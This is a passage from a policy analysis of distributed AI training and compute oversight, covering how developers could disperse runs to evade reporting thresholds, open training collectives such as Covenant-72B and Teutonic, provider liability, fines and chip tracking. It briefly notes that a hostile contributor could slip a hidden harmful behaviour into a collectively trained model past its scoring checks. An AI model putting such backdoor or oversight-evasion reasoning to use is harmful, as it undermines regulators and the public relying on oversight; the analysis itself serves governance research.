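A startup's training run leaves records well beyond its cloud account. Investors want to know how the company has spent their money, and a $16.5 million bill is hard to hide from them. Salaries show that it employs people who can train models. If it buys chips, its suppliers have invoices and delivery addresses. In Transformer, Heim and Pilz argue that nobody is likely to build large data centres in secret because they are expensive and because suitable sites and chips are scarce. Their argument is strongest for sites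 big enough to need new power connections and much weaker for a few hundred rented chips.

These people do not necessarily inform the government. Investors may prefer to keep quiet about a breach that would lower the value of their shares, and a supplier has no reason to suspect an ordinary order. The records are most useful once an investigator has a reason to ask for them.

More people also means more chances that someone will talk. Suppose 50 people know about the run, including directors, investors and accountants as well as engineers. If each has the 0.41 per cent yearly chance of talking derived from the FBI hair analysts, the chance of a leak is 5 per cent in a three-month rented run and 34 per cent in a two-year run on dispersed hardware. The yearly figure is very uncertain, but a startup that rents enough chips to finish quickly is much less likely to have a leak during the run.

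Startups also usually want attention. They publish results to recruit engineers and raise more money. Pluralis released the code for its distributed run. A company that hid its main achievement would find recruiting and fundraising harder. A wealthy individual has no investors to satisfy and may not need publicity.

A startup eventually has to sell something, and then customers and rivals can test its model and a regulator can ask how the company trained it. But outsiders can't tell from the model's quality how much computation the company used, because a developer with better methods might get the same result with a third as much. The company could therefore claim that it had trained efficiently, and an outsider would need its records to prove otherwise.

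A startup could also train a large "teacher" model above the threshold, keep it private, and use its outputs to train a smaller model for sale with less computation than the threshold. Ansari attributes this argument to Pistillo and Villalobos. The approach may be a loophole or a breach, depending on how a law counts the teacher's computation. It works equally well when the teacher is trained on a single cluster.

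### Where dispersal makes the difference

The next table applies the counterfactual test to a startup or individual with $30 million to $1 billion, using the same better-than-even cut-off. The verdicts are judgements based on the costs and risks above.

| Kind of oversight | Without distributed training | With distributed training | Does it move the actor? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported duties on models (EU, California) | Can rent one cluster and not report the run | Same result at higher cost | No | High |
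| Cluster registration at the old US level | $1 billion buys about 20,000 H100s, below the limit of at least 50,000 | Still below the limit | No | High |
| Cloud checks on each customer's total computation, with no sharing | Can use several companies in sequence | Can use them in parallel | No | Moderate |
| Cloud checks on the size of each cluster, with no sharing | A large cluster would be reported | Can divide 10^25 FLOP among about ten companies | Yes, at 10^25 | Moderate |
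| Cloud checks with shared records | Likely to be noticed | Likely to be noticed unless it can hide its identity or use outside suppliers | Probably not | Moderate |
| Treaty with a limit of 16 H100-equivalents | One lawful-looking site falls just short of 10^24 in two years; a larger secret site might go unnoticed | Could reach 10^25 in two years from 34 small sites | Possibly, at 10^25 | Low |

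European law gives a startup particularly little reason to use tiny sites. After efficiency losses, the $31 million run produces a model that a single site could match with 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $6.4 million to rent. Because that is below the European threshold, the startup could legally train an equally good model for about a fifth of the money, without the duties it was trying to avoid.

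The fourth row shows most clearly how distributed training helps this class. A reporting limit based on cluster size would stop an evader from using one large cluster for a few weeks at a time, but low-communication training would let it use ten smaller ones instead. To have a better than even chance of staying undetected for three months, it would need to keep the monthly risk of discovery below about 21 per cent, which seems achievable if each cloud company sees only its own part of the run. The main doubt is technical, because nobody has shown that a run of this size works across ten commercial clouds.

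Under a treaty, the same model would be valuable because it would be well ahead of any legal one. But the operator would have to keep the whole project's risk of detection below 2.8 per cent a month for two years. Even if the sites were the only source of risk, each of the 34 could have no more than about a 1-in-1,200 chance of exposing the project in any month. The operator would also have to obtain 544 untracked chips.

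A single secret building with 1,000 H100s would cost about $50 million and, if nobody found it, could reach 10^25 FLOP in five months and produce a better model than 34 small sites. Its operator could accept a monthly risk of discovery of nearly 13 per cent. Dispersal therefore changes the result only if searchers are good at finding buildings of that size but poor at finding 34 small sites, and nobody has measured how well they find either.

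A wealthy individual is more likely than a startup to attempt hidden training. Few investors would put money into a company whose only product was illegal to train, and the company could not openly sell the model to pay them back. An individual with $100 million could pay for the hardware without investors and keep the model for private use, but would still have to find about 20 people willing to build and run it for two years.

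## Who answers for a model trained by an open collective?

An open collective trains a model in public, on chips that many independent owners contribute. An overseer can often detect and follow the run on a website. It is harder to decide who owes the legal duties when dozens of strangers did the computing, but the best-known runs have all had an identifiable organiser, which usually settles who is responsible. Stopping a run is more difficult, because the contributors can continue it without the organisers.

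### Who supplies what

A small team normally designs the model, chooses the training text and writes the software, while other people supply the chips. Prime Intellect organised INTELLECT-1 this way, and only approved participants could join. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants supplied at most 14 machines at a time.

Nous Research decides which models to train and on what data, although its *The Next Phase of Psyche* says the training runs have "no human intermediary". Smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain together), only coordinate the machines that carry out Nous's choices.

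Contributors to INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B each held a full copy of the model they were training. Pluralis splits each model across machines, so a contributor may never have a usable copy. Anyone can download INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B and a version of Nous's Consilience 40B from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

The next table compares four runs. MMLU questions have four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25 per cent.

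| Run and organiser | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Participants | Who could join | MMLU score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 machines at once | Approved participants | 32.7% | Jaghouar and colleagues; Lidin and colleagues |
| Consilience 40B (Nous Research) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | About 2.9 × 10^23 | – | Approved participants | 24.2% | Lidin and colleagues |
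| Node-0 (Pluralis) | 7.5 billion | 36 billion | 1.6 × 10^21 | 303 | Anyone with a suitable GPU | – | Snewin |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | At least 70 in total, up to 20 per round | Anyone with enough hardware | 67.1% | Lidin and colleagues |

Pluralis also trained an 8-billion-parameter model, which Epoch AI listed among the largest decentralised runs in December 2025.

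Consilience 40B did no better than guessing on MMLU, and INTELLECT-1 did only slightly better. LLaMA-2-7B, a smaller model that Meta trained conventionally on 2 trillion tokens, scored 41.7 per cent in the same comparison. Nous presented Consilience mainly as proof that its network could train a large model. Of the four models, only Covenant-72B has general test scores close to those of a conventionally trained model of its size.

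### How Covenant AI checked and paid strangers

Covenant AI organised its run on Bittensor, a network that pays people for AI work in a token called TAO. Bittensor consists of "subnets", each devoted to one task. According to CVJ.CH's *Bittensor und TAO*, a subnet's owner pays a registration fee and sets its rules, miners do the AI work, and validators deposit TAO and grade the miners. The network combines the grades to calculate each miner's payment. A subnet can have up to 64 validators and 192 miners.

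The run began on subnet 3 in September 2025. Anyone could join without approval, but Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One* advised that a miner needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, or the equivalent, to be competitive, which rules out nearly everyone with a home computer.

Paying strangers for computing invites cheating, since a miner could send random numbers or copy someone else's work. Covenant AI's answer was a scoring system called Gauntlet. Lidin and colleagues describe how it worked in each round:

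1. Each miner trained its copy of the model for 30 steps on text that the system had assigned to it. It then uploaded a compressed update to its own folder on Cloudflare, a commercial storage service. The folder's location was visible to everyone on the network.
2. A validator ran quick checks on every miner, for example that it was online and that its copy of the model matched the shared one.
3. For a sample of miners, the validator measured the model's loss on a small amount of text, applied the miner's update and measured the loss again. A larger fall earned a better score.
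4. The validator compared the improvement on the miner's assigned text with the improvement on other text. A miner whose update helped more with the other text got a negative score, because it had probably not trained on its own share.
5. The validator combined these results with a running ranking of the miners and selected up to 20 updates.
6. Every miner downloaded the selected updates and averaged them, after scaling them so that no unusually large update could dominate.

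Suppose, using invented figures, that the loss starts at 2.500. An honest miner's update might lower it to 2.490 on the miner's assigned text and 2.494 on other text. If a second miner copied that update, it would lower the loss most on the first miner's text, so it would probably fail the comparison.

Miners earned rewards according to their scores. Covenant AI kept slightly more miners active than there were places, so a replacement was ready when one left. On average, 16.9 miners contributed to each round. The total of 70 participants is a minimum because accounts can change hands without changing the count.

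Gauntlet checks whether an update improves the model, but not how the miner produced it. Covenant AI could not measure exactly how many tokens the miners processed, because the miners sent only updates and could alter their software to work faster. It estimated the total from the number of miners, their expected batch sizes and the number of steps, and corrected for failed uploads. A law with a compute threshold would have to rely on an estimate of this kind.

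### About as good as a model from 2023

Meta used about 8.4 × 10^23 operations to train Llama 2 70B, which it released in 2023. Training Covenant-72B took 43 per cent less computation, and the model did slightly worse overall. It averaged 69.6 per cent across the seven tests that Lidin and colleagues ran, compared with 71.3 per cent for Llama 2. It did better on MMLU and an easy science exam, and worse on the other five tests, by up to 5.4 percentage points.

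Results for the chat models are more mixed. Covenant's chat model scored 26.3 per cent on a test of competition mathematics, against 10.7 for Llama 2, and was much better at following instructions exactly, but it was 8 to 9 points behind on two tests of multi-step reasoning. Better training data could explain much of its lead in mathematics and instruction-following, because Covenant AI finished the run with higher-quality text that included instructions, mathematics and code.

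K2, a 65-billion-parameter model trained in one data centre, is a closer match because its training used a similar amount of computation. It averaged 69.3 per cent on the same seven tests. This suggests that distributed training did not severely harm performance, although the two models' training data also differed.

Covenant-72B is not competitive today. Clark wrote in March 2026 that people would have been pleased to use such a model in 2023 or 2024, and noted that it was trained on about 160 chips, while frontier developers use tens to hundreds of thousands.

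### Can collectives catch up?

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised runs used about a thousandth of the computation of the largest conventional ones. Decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs were growing about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years.

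Epoch AI thinks training at frontier scale over the internet is technically feasible. INTELLECT-1 used only two basic methods of reducing traffic. Epoch AI estimates that stronger compression could allow a run with 64 times as much computation, and that sending data while the chips are still computing could allow another fourfold increase. Together, these changes would take a run like INTELLECT-1 to about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, above the European threshold.

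Finding enough chips is the harder part. Using Folding@home and Bitcoin as guides, Epoch AI estimated that collectives could eventually train models with 50 to 5,000 times more computation than they used in 2025. It concluded they were unlikely to gather frontier amounts of computing power this decade. It also thought their rapid growth could last another three to six years, but at 20-fold a year they would reach even the 5,000-fold upper estimate in less than three.

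The starting point may also have been lower than Epoch AI believed. Epoch AI estimated the effective speed of Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10^17 operations per second, 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. But Lidin and colleagues' figures for batch size and round length imply only about 8 × 10^16 with 20 miners, nearly 4,000 times slower than the data centre. At that speed, the network would take about four years to reach 10^25 operations.

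Growth also seems to have slowed. Covenant-72B, announced in March 2026, used eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect reported in December 2024. That is a little over fivefold a year, about the same as at the frontier. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but collectives growing at this rate would never catch up. Continuing the 20-fold trend would have required a run of roughly 10^25 operations by December 2026.

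Several projects have claimed larger models than Covenant-72B. 0G Labs (2026) announced that it had trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025 with technology developed with China Mobile. This is the company's own claim, and in March 2026 the company was only beginning a public retraining, with the weights promised for release. Macrocosmos, which runs another Bittensor subnet, trained Orion-100B on 48 A100 chips in five American data centres, according to TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*. The article calls it the largest decentralised run ever announced, although 0G Labs had already claimed a bigger model. Orion-100B also probably took less computation than Covenant-72B, because even at peak speed 48 A100s would need about a year to perform as many operations as Covenant-72B's miners did. Orion-100B wasn't open to strangers, since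 Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* still lists open participation as a future aim.

### A trillion parameters, and a quarrel over who was in charge

The boldest plan came from Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves. After Covenant AI left the network in April 2026, he rebuilt subnet 3 under the name Teutonic and wrote on Discord, "We are going to train 1 Trillion." TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* (2026) reproduces the message. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells blockchain services, gave a date of mid-to-late May.

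By August, the subnet had produced a model with 8.6 billion parameters. The subnet's own description of the model, dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, records a competition from 2 June to 10 August. greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* describes the next model as having 110 billion parameters, all still random because training had not begun. That page is on an individual's account, so it is weak evidence of the subnet's plans. Either way, the subnet was far from having a trained trillion-parameter model that summer.

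Under the Chinchilla rule, a trillion-parameter model needs about 20 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above California's threshold. Covenant AI's network of 20 miners would have taken nearly 50 years to train it. A full subnet of 192 such miners would need about five years, not counting any efficiency lost by averaging so many copies of the model. A model that uses only some of its parameters for each token would need less computation.

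When Covenant AI left, its founder, Sam Dare, accused Steeves of suspending payments to its subnets, removing its control of its community channels, retiring its infrastructure without agreement, and selling tokens to pressure it. Steeves replied that he had no power to suspend payments, that he had sold less than 1 per cent of what he had invested in Dare's teams, and that Dare had closed the channels himself. He admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts, and said he did not understand the accusation about infrastructure. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports both accounts, but neither is independently confirmed.

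Dare's broader complaint matters more to a regulator. Three people jointly control upgrades to the network, an arrangement Dare dismissed in The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* as only the appearance of shared control. Dare also claimed that Steeves effectively controls the three, and Steeves's reply did not address this. Either way, a network advertised as having no centre depends on a few publicly named people.

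### Who is the provider?

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a provider as a person or body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether paid or free. When a consortium develops a model, the Commission's guidelines usually treat the coordinator as the provider, although the consortium itself may be the provider, depending on the facts.

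Covenant AI fits this definition well. It chose the design and the training text, named the model and published it. It also managed the run throughout, extending the training schedule when fewer miners took part than it had planned for and changing the settings when the loss stopped falling. Prime Intellect and Nous Research played much the same role in their own runs.

The other candidates are much weaker:

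- **Code authors.** The people behind HiveMind, the library that Pluralis used, wrote a general tool and did not decide what anyone would train with it. Treating them as providers would make the authors of almost any training software responsible for other people's models.
- **Contributors.** A Covenant miner typically supplied about a seventeenth of the updates in a round and could not choose the model or its name. It might not know who the other miners were.
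- **Token holders.** Most are closer to shareholders, with a financial interest but no part in the training. Large holders who act as validators are different. In Covenant AI's run, the leading validator also kept the saved copies of the model that latecomers needed.

An unincorporated group may still be liable as a whole. In *CFTC v. Ooki DAO* (2023), an American court held that a group of token holders who ran a trading platform by voting was a "person" under commodities law. Ooki never defended itself in court, so the ruling is a limited precedent, and the case did not involve AI.

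California's SB 53 applies to a person who has trained a frontier model, or initiated its training, and has used or intends to use more than 10^26 operations to train it. A coordinator clearly initiates the training, but one that owns no chips could argue that the contributors used the computing power, and each contributor could argue that it used far less than the threshold. A court might well reject the coordinator's argument, since it would exempt any developer who got others to supply the chips. The legislature could remove the doubt by counting computation that a developer arranges as well as computation it performs.

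For now, these arguments have little effect on the heavier duties. Training Covenant-72B took about a twentieth of the computation at which European law presumes systemic risk, and less than a two-hundredth of California's threshold. Covenant-72B and Consilience 40B both passed the lower European threshold of 10^23 FLOP, so they probably count as general-purpose models if their developers have placed them on the European market. The Act exempts openly licensed models below the systemic-risk level from most of the documentation duties, but their providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

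The organiser of an open collective can estimate beforehand whether a training run will pass 10^25 operations, so it can notify the Commission in advance. Epoch AI's techniques might make a run of that size possible, and 192 miners like Covenant's would complete it in about five months. The organiser cannot be sure how many people will join, so the finishing date is uncertain. But it sets the number of parameters and a target number of tokens, and multiplying the two by six gives a good estimate of the total operations.

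Teutonic is a harder case. Each miner privately trains a copy of the current best model, the "king", and submits the result, rather than combining updates with other miners. The new version replaces the king if it predicts text better by a small margin that is very unlikely to be due to chance. According to dendriteholdings, challengers won 203 of 2,163 such contests. Miners could use any hardware, text and amount of training.

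Nobody therefore knows how much computation went into the final model. To calculate the total, the organiser would need figures from each miner whose winning version led to the final model, and those miners may be anonymous. The organiser is still the best candidate for provider, because the European definition of a provider covers someone who has a model developed. But the organiser would struggle to produce even a summary of the training text. The model's description doesn't name the 12 datasets that the subnet used for evaluation.

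The payment rule adds to the secrecy because the reigning king receives all the subnet's rewards, according to TAO Daily, so a miner has good reason not to tell rivals how it won. Another Bittensor team had already moved away from this approach, and its paper, *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025), lists "winner-takes-all" rewards among the core problems of its subnet's earlier design.

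Teutonic-I scored 75.3 per cent on MMLU, higher than Covenant-72B, which has about eight times as many parameters. No outsider has reproduced the result, and the description does not mention any check for test questions in the training data.

### Stopping a run

An authority that wanted to stop Covenant AI's run could have started with Covenant AI. It could also have ordered Cloudflare to close the miners' storage folders, or approached the operators of the leading validator. The Opentensor Foundation controls the machines that approve new entries on Bittensor's blockchain, according to CVJ.CH, so an order against the foundation might have halted payments. About 20 miners were active at once, each using expensive data-centre chips, so there were few contributors to trace.

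The Covenant-72B run was therefore much easier to stop than a fully peer-to-peer run, which would continue even if any one participant dropped out. Kryś and colleagues worry about such runs, but nobody has achieved one yet.

Because the code and saved models are public, somebody else could restart training from the latest published version even after a successful shutdown order against the organiser. Events on subnet 3 suggest how quickly this could happen. Steeves had a replacement running within four days of Covenant AI's departure, although it started with a new and much smaller model. BlockEden.xyz reports that miners also restarted Covenant AI's three subnets from its published code. In TAO Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit*, the co-founder of another project argued that a subnet is an open network of contributors and does not depend on one person.

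Restarting the software is easier than replacing the chips. A new organiser would still need about 20 groups of eight B200s to train at Covenant's pace. If an authority removed half of those groups, the run would take twice as long, unless the rewards attracted replacements. An authority can deter replacements by making participation illegal or blocking the rewards, but it needs other countries to cooperate if most of the miners are abroad.

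Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone. Covenant AI released its weights under an Apache licence, which lets anyone copy and modify them. An order against Covenant AI could remove its own copy but not those on other people's computers. Kryś and colleagues note that running a large model for many users still takes specialised chips, so authorities would retain some control over large-scale use.

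### Could a secret developer hide inside a collective?

A secret developer that had a collective train a model on its behalf would gain no exclusive advantage under the open designs described above. Covenant's miners needed the full model to take part, so rivals would have had it as soon as the developer did. The developer could fine-tune the finished model privately, but it can do the same with any other open-weight model. The collective would therefore help only if it published a better model than those already available.

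A collective would also make poor cover for hidden training. The owner of an undeclared group of chips might claim to be mining for a public run, which would explain the electricity bill and the regular network traffic. But Bittensor's ledger keeps time-stamped records of contributions. An inspector could ask the owner to prove which account was theirs, then compare that account's record with the number of chips on the site. Miners in Covenant's run spent most of each round training, so their chips had little time for another job.

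MIRI's treaty draft counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster, so an owner who gave this excuse would in effect be admitting to taking part in an undeclared cluster. The draft would also require inspectors to approve a public run the size of Covenant-72B, because it falls between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

A hostile contributor could do more damage from inside. Gauntlet rewards updates that lower the loss on small samples of text. An update that also taught the model a harmful hidden behaviour could in principle pass, and the organiser might not find out until after publication.

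### The case for openness and the case for concern

Supporters of collectives worry that a few companies could own the most useful technology and decide who may use it. Long (2024) argues in *Decentralized Training Looms* that collective training would guarantee public access to capable models and let researchers outside the large companies experiment. Long, who works at Pluralis, also thinks that paid networks could one day assemble more computing power than any company. Bitcoin mining used an average of about 17 gigawatts in 2022, many times the power of today's largest AI data centres. But Bitcoin's machines cannot train models, so this is evidence only of how much hardware payment can attract.

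Kryś and colleagues see other benefits. People who would never give a company their private data might let a shared model learn from it on their own machines. Countries could also cooperate on a model without sending their data across borders.

The same openness is also a reason for concern. Criminals can download a model that is open to everyone, and its organisers may not want to restrict it. Long wants the result to be "uncensored", and dendriteholdings documents no safety training for Teutonic-I. Epoch AI adds that collectives can train models up to a certain size without a large data centre, which limits regulation that relies on finding such centres.

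How serious this is depends on which other models people can download. DeepSeek has published the weights of DeepSeek-V3, which took about seven times as much computation to train as Covenant-72B, so a criminal who wants a capable model doesn't need a collective. Kryś and colleagues accept that governments may not need to intervene if collectives stay well behind the frontier and defences improve. They expect collectives to matter more if the companies that now publish their weights stop. A treaty that halted larger training runs would have a similar effect, because a collective's model could then be the most capable one available to download.

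## Which oversight measures work against which actors?

A duty to report large training runs changes a developer's behaviour only if the authorities can identify the developer, the developer has something to lose, and it expects to be caught if it doesn't report. Large AI firms and most startups meet the first two conditions. They also have little reason to hide a run by splitting it across many small sites, because that would cost far more than filing the reports. A ban on large runs would give them a reason, because obeying it would mean giving up the model. To enforce a ban, an authority would need ways to find chips, payments or people willing to talk, and most of these methods are still proposals.

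### What a fine has to outweigh

The expected penalty for breaking a rule is the chance of getting caught multiplied by what the offender then loses. For example, a 10 per cent chance of a $10 million fine is an expected penalty of $1 million.

A developer whose run is above a threshold has three options:

- It can report the run, which costs C in staff time, tests and documents.
- It can train at one site and not report the run, at an expected cost of p₁ × L, where p₁ is the chance of detection and L is the loss.
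- It can disperse the run and not report it, at an expected cost of D + p₂ × L, where D is the extra cost of dispersal and p₂ is a lower chance of detection.

If D is greater than C, reporting is cheaper than dispersal even for a developer that is certain nobody would find the sites.

California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, according to Rahman. Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table compares these maximum fines with the extra hardware cost of dispersal, using the earlier estimates for dispersed and single-site runs and an exchange rate of $1.15 to the euro.

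| Developer and rule | Maximum fine | Extra hardware cost of dispersal | Extra cost divided by fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any developer, SB 53 (10^26 FLOP) | $1 million | $3.7 billion | 3,700 |
| Startup with no sales, EU (10^25 FLOP) | $17 million | $21 million | 1.2 |
| Company with $1 billion in sales, EU | $30 million | $21 million | 0.7 |
| Company with $40 billion in sales, EU | $1.2 billion | $21 million | 0.02 |

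In the first two rows, dispersal costs more than the fine, even if the authorities are certain to catch a developer that doesn't disperse. In the last row, dispersal costs much less than the fine, but the company can avoid both by reporting the run. Dispersal is worth considering only if reporting would cost more than $21 million. Some duties could cost that much if they delayed a product, but the dispersed run takes two years and would delay it much longer.

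Firms are more likely to be tempted to leave a run at a single site unreported. Suppose complying costs $2 million, an invented figure. The startup with no sales would expect to save money by breaking the European rule if it thought the chance of a maximum fine was below about 12 per cent. For the company with $40 billion in sales, the chance would have to be below 0.2 per cent. The European fine is therefore a much stronger deterrent for large firms. A single SB 53 penalty is less than the assumed cost of complying, so it would not by itself deter either company.

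Companies have other reasons to obey. A firm that lied to a regulator could lose customers, investors and staff, and the Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model from the European market. These losses matter most to established firms and much less to someone who never intended to sell the model.

### How a ban changes the sum

Under a ban, the developer can no longer get the model by filling in forms. Suppose that a secret model trained with 10^25 FLOP is worth $200 million to its owner, that the run costs $36 million including wages, and that the owner gets nothing if inspectors find it. The run is worth attempting if

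(1 − p) × 200 − 36 − p × L > 0

where p is the chance of discovery and L is the penalty in millions of dollars. With a penalty of $1 million, the owner would go ahead unless the chance of discovery was above 82 per cent. With a penalty of $500 million, a 23 per cent chance would be enough to deter it. Apart from the cost of the hardware, these figures are invented, but they show that a ban needs either very large penalties or a high chance of detection.

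Large fines deter only actors that can pay them. A criminal group that has spent its last $2 million on chips loses no more from a $500 million fine than from a small one, so lawmakers would have to threaten its members with prison. A government does not fine its own secret programme, and although other countries could threaten sanctions or sabotage, they would first have to find the programme.

### Seven measures and one author's ratings

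Rahman rates six measures on how well they would work against state and non-state evaders and how much they would burden everyone else. Rahman also discusses a seventh measure, financial intelligence, but does not rate it.

| Measure | Against non-state actors | Against states | Burden on others | Does Rahman recommend it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
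| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit on unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Financial intelligence | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Yes, in the text |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Bandwidth caps | High | Low | Extreme | No |

The ratings are one researcher's judgement, without figures for how many evaders each measure would catch. They assume that a government has already put each measure in place, which is why Rahman rates bandwidth caps as highly effective against non-state actors despite considering them infeasible. The "non-state" column covers both criminal gangs and the largest AI companies, which have very little in common as evaders.

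### Tracking the chips

A chip registry records who owns each AI chip, and owners must report when they acquire, transfer or scrap one. A registry is more useful against dispersed training runs because they need more chips for the same result.

Location checks would show whether the chips were where the registry lists them. In one proposed method, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random challenge, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem farther away than it is.

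Location reporting can show that a chip is in the wrong country, which is what export controls require. It is much less useful for finding 34 small sites within one country, because inspectors need an address. Rahman argues that chips reporting their positions would let the authorities find the sites, and that many chips going silent would alert them. Silent chips would still alert the authorities even if the reported locations were imprecise.

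The registry would also have to be nearly complete. If it missed one in a thousand of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, about 20,000 would be untracked. That is too few for the dispersed run at 10^26 FLOP but 37 times the number needed for the run at 10^25 FLOP. An evader would still have to collect them from their various owners.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the closest thing to location tracking in commercial use. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use the tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs (TechRadar, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*), or about 0.5 per cent of the world's frontier chips. Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery, but has not announced any penalty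 for customers who don't comply.

Nvidia Fleet Intelligence is software that customers install on their servers to send operating data to Nvidia. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that it supports Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Only the newer two generations can also prove cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. Rahman's cheapest simulated runs use H100s and GH200s, which are Hopper chips, and A100s, which are older. The software may help an honest cloud company show where its chips are, but a secret operator can choose not to install it.

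A chip's location also does not show who is using it. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to stop Chinese firms from evading export controls by renting computing power in other countries. The rule covers who may use the chips and does not require American developers to disclose their own training.

### The chip bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act would turn some of this into law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42–0 in March 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with two other bills on chip exports. Congress had not yet passed the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

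The Chip Security Act directs the Commerce Department to require that advanced AI chips sent abroad have a mechanism for tracking their location or checking the owner's stock. It does not cover chips that stay in the United States, so it would not reveal a distributed training run there. It also does not require real-time tracking of chips abroad. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that the committee's version did not force companies to add location tracking or remote shutdown, and that it let the Commerce Department grant exemptions.

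*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which gives the department a year to impose the requirement and lists "periodic on-site audits" among the acceptable mechanisms. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the chips first. The objection is sound for audits at fixed intervals, but the department could choose surprise visits.

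The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they put nothing in writing and that the company did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's announcement about Fleet Intelligence a few weeks later is better evidence that some form of tracking is feasible.

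A meter built into each chip could go further by counting the chip's operations. Ansari describes one design with up to 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, all of which would have to approve further use. They would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100's area. H100s already have counters that record operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop a secure meter, then another four years to get it into enough chips. Even then, a total for one chip would not show whether the chip had been training a model or answering customers' questions.

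### Rewards for informers

Whistleblower programmes need no new hardware, so they could start while most chips remain untracked. The usual model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties and protects them from retaliation.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would apply the same percentages to reports of illegal chip exports. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the government would have to set up a secure website for tips within 120 days and open an investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible tip. Employers could not fire or harass staff who made lawful reports.

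The Senate passed the bill without opposition on 20 May 2026. The House received it the next day and has held it since without sending it to a committee, according to Congress Docket. A House committee had approved a companion bill by 43 votes to 1 in April (wtfvote.us, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*). By early December the House had apparently passed neither bill, and neither was among the three that leaders had attached to the defence package. Unless Congress passes one of them before new members take office on 3 January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

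The bill covers smuggling, so an engineer who reported a secret training run on legally bought chips would get nothing from it. Rahman proposes a parallel programme for unauthorised training. If that programme paid informers a share of the fines, small fines would produce small rewards. An informer would get at most $300,000 from an SB 53 penalty of $1 million. That is about 18 months' pay for a specialist who earns $200,000 a year and might never work in the industry again. The maximum European fine for a startup would provide a stronger incentive, with a reward of up to €4.5 million.

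A reward set as a share of the fine is worth nothing if the offender has no money left, as might happen with a criminal group. A fixed reward paid from public funds would avoid this. If rewards tripled the highest leak rate used earlier, the chance of a leak from a two-year project with 20 insiders would rise from 15 to 39 per cent.

Rewards are weakest against foreign states, whose engineers may not trust another government to pay and may be unable to leave the country to collect the money.

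### Why limit memory?

The original MIRI treaty draft limited unregistered clusters by computing power alone, so an evader could choose slower chips with more memory. The amended draft also requires registration of any cluster with more high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory attached to AI chips) than 16 H100s have, which is 1,280 gigabytes.

The next table shows the effect on the three types of chip in Rahman's cheapest runs.

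| Chip | Most chips at a site under the original limit | Their memory | Most chips under the amended limit | Their computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16 | 1,280 gigabytes | 16 | 16 H100-equivalents |
| GH200 | 16 | 2,304 gigabytes | 8 | 8 H100-equivalents |
| A100 (80 gigabytes) | 50 | 4,000 gigabytes | 16 | 5 H100-equivalents |

The limit cuts the largest model an unregistered site can hold from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion. An evader would then have to over-train a smaller model or split a larger one between sites.

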